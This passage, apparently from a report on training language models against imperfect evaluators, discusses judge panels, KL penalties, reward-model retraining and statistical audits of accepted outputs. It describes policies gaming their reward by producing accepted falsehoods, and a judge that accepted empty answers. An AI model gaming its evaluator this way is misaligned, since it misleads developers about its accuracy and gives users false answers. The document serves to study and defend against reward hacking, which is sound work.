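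Real evaluators fall somewhere between these two cases. Averaging four judges didn't prevent the collapse in grade-school mathematics. *Helping or Herding?* (2024), cited by Moya and colleagues, found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. However, Qiu and colleagues found that groups of experts usually identified honest models better than their best member did alone, and that the advantage grew with group size. A panel is therefore most useful when its members get their evidence in different ways, for example one from web search, one from a curated database and one from a specialist's notes.

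### Early stopping, drift limits and retraining

The collapse in grade-school mathematics showed that developers need some reliable labels to know when to stop training. Error rates at the start of training cannot replace those labels. Moya and colleagues simulated three training runs that began with the same acceptance rate and the same share of accepted errors, and differed only in what the rejected outputs were like. Correctness fell almost from the beginning in one run, rose and then fell in another, and kept rising in the third.

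Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting model can slow the growth of accepted falsehoods. In the ideal policy that Shapira and colleagues analyse, outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions. The 60/5/35 policy would then keep producing 12 truths for every accepted falsehood, however long it trained. Real training may not reach this ideal policy, which would still produce accepted falsehoods.

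The KL penalty is less reliable when an evaluator gives a few outputs very large scores. Moya and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, on how the penalty fails in this case. A rough calculation shows why. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the evaluator mistakenly gives that output a score of 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10. Verdicts of 1 and 0 avoid this problem because no output can score more than 1.

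Retraining the evaluator on the policy's current outputs addresses the drop in accuracy that Razin and colleagues measured when a reward model judged outputs unlike its training data. The new labels must come from a more reliable source, because an evaluator retrained on its own judgments would relearn its old mistakes. The policy may also find new weaknesses after each round, so a single round is unlikely to be enough. Moya and colleagues cite a 2026 study of "alignment collapse" when developers alternate between training the policy and retraining the reward model.

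### How to test whether the evaluator is good enough

Developers can test an evaluator by auditing outputs it accepts. They should group the outputs by topic and difficulty and draw a random sample from each group. An audit before training shows which mistakes the evaluator would reward from the start, as Zhang's check did for programming exercises. Repeating the audit during training shows whether those mistakes are becoming more common and whether new ones have appeared.

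An audit of the evaluator should use a source that plays no part in the reward. If the evaluator checks claims against Wikipedia, an audit that also uses Wikipedia will miss the same errors, so specialists or original documents would be better. If audit labels are used to correct the evaluator, they also influence the reward, so the final test needs separate labels.

If a share x of the outputs the evaluator accepts is false, an auditor who checks n of them at random and makes no mistakes has a (1 − x)ⁿ chance of finding no falsehoods. For x = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. Finding none in 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%.

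| Accepted outputs checked, none false | Upper limit on the share of falsehoods (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The last row has the same error rate as Hilton's 99.9% target, though that target concerns negligent falsehoods among all unhedged claims. A single falsehood in 300 raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Developers who find one can't keep drawing new samples until one has none, because repeated attempts make a lucky result more likely.

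A clean sample is also weak evidence about kinds of output that rarely appear in it. If 3% of the accepted outputs answer questions about popular misconceptions, a general sample of 300 will contain only about nine of them. Finding no falsehoods among nine outputs is compatible with a rate of up to 28%. To get the 1% limit for every group, developers need 300 outputs from each, so ten topics at three levels of difficulty require 9,000 checks. If the true rate were 1% in all 30 groups, one or two would still, on average, produce a clean sample by chance.

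The limit applies only to the policy that produced the sample. For example, an audit done before the policy learned to write empty answers would probably not have revealed that the judge accepted them.
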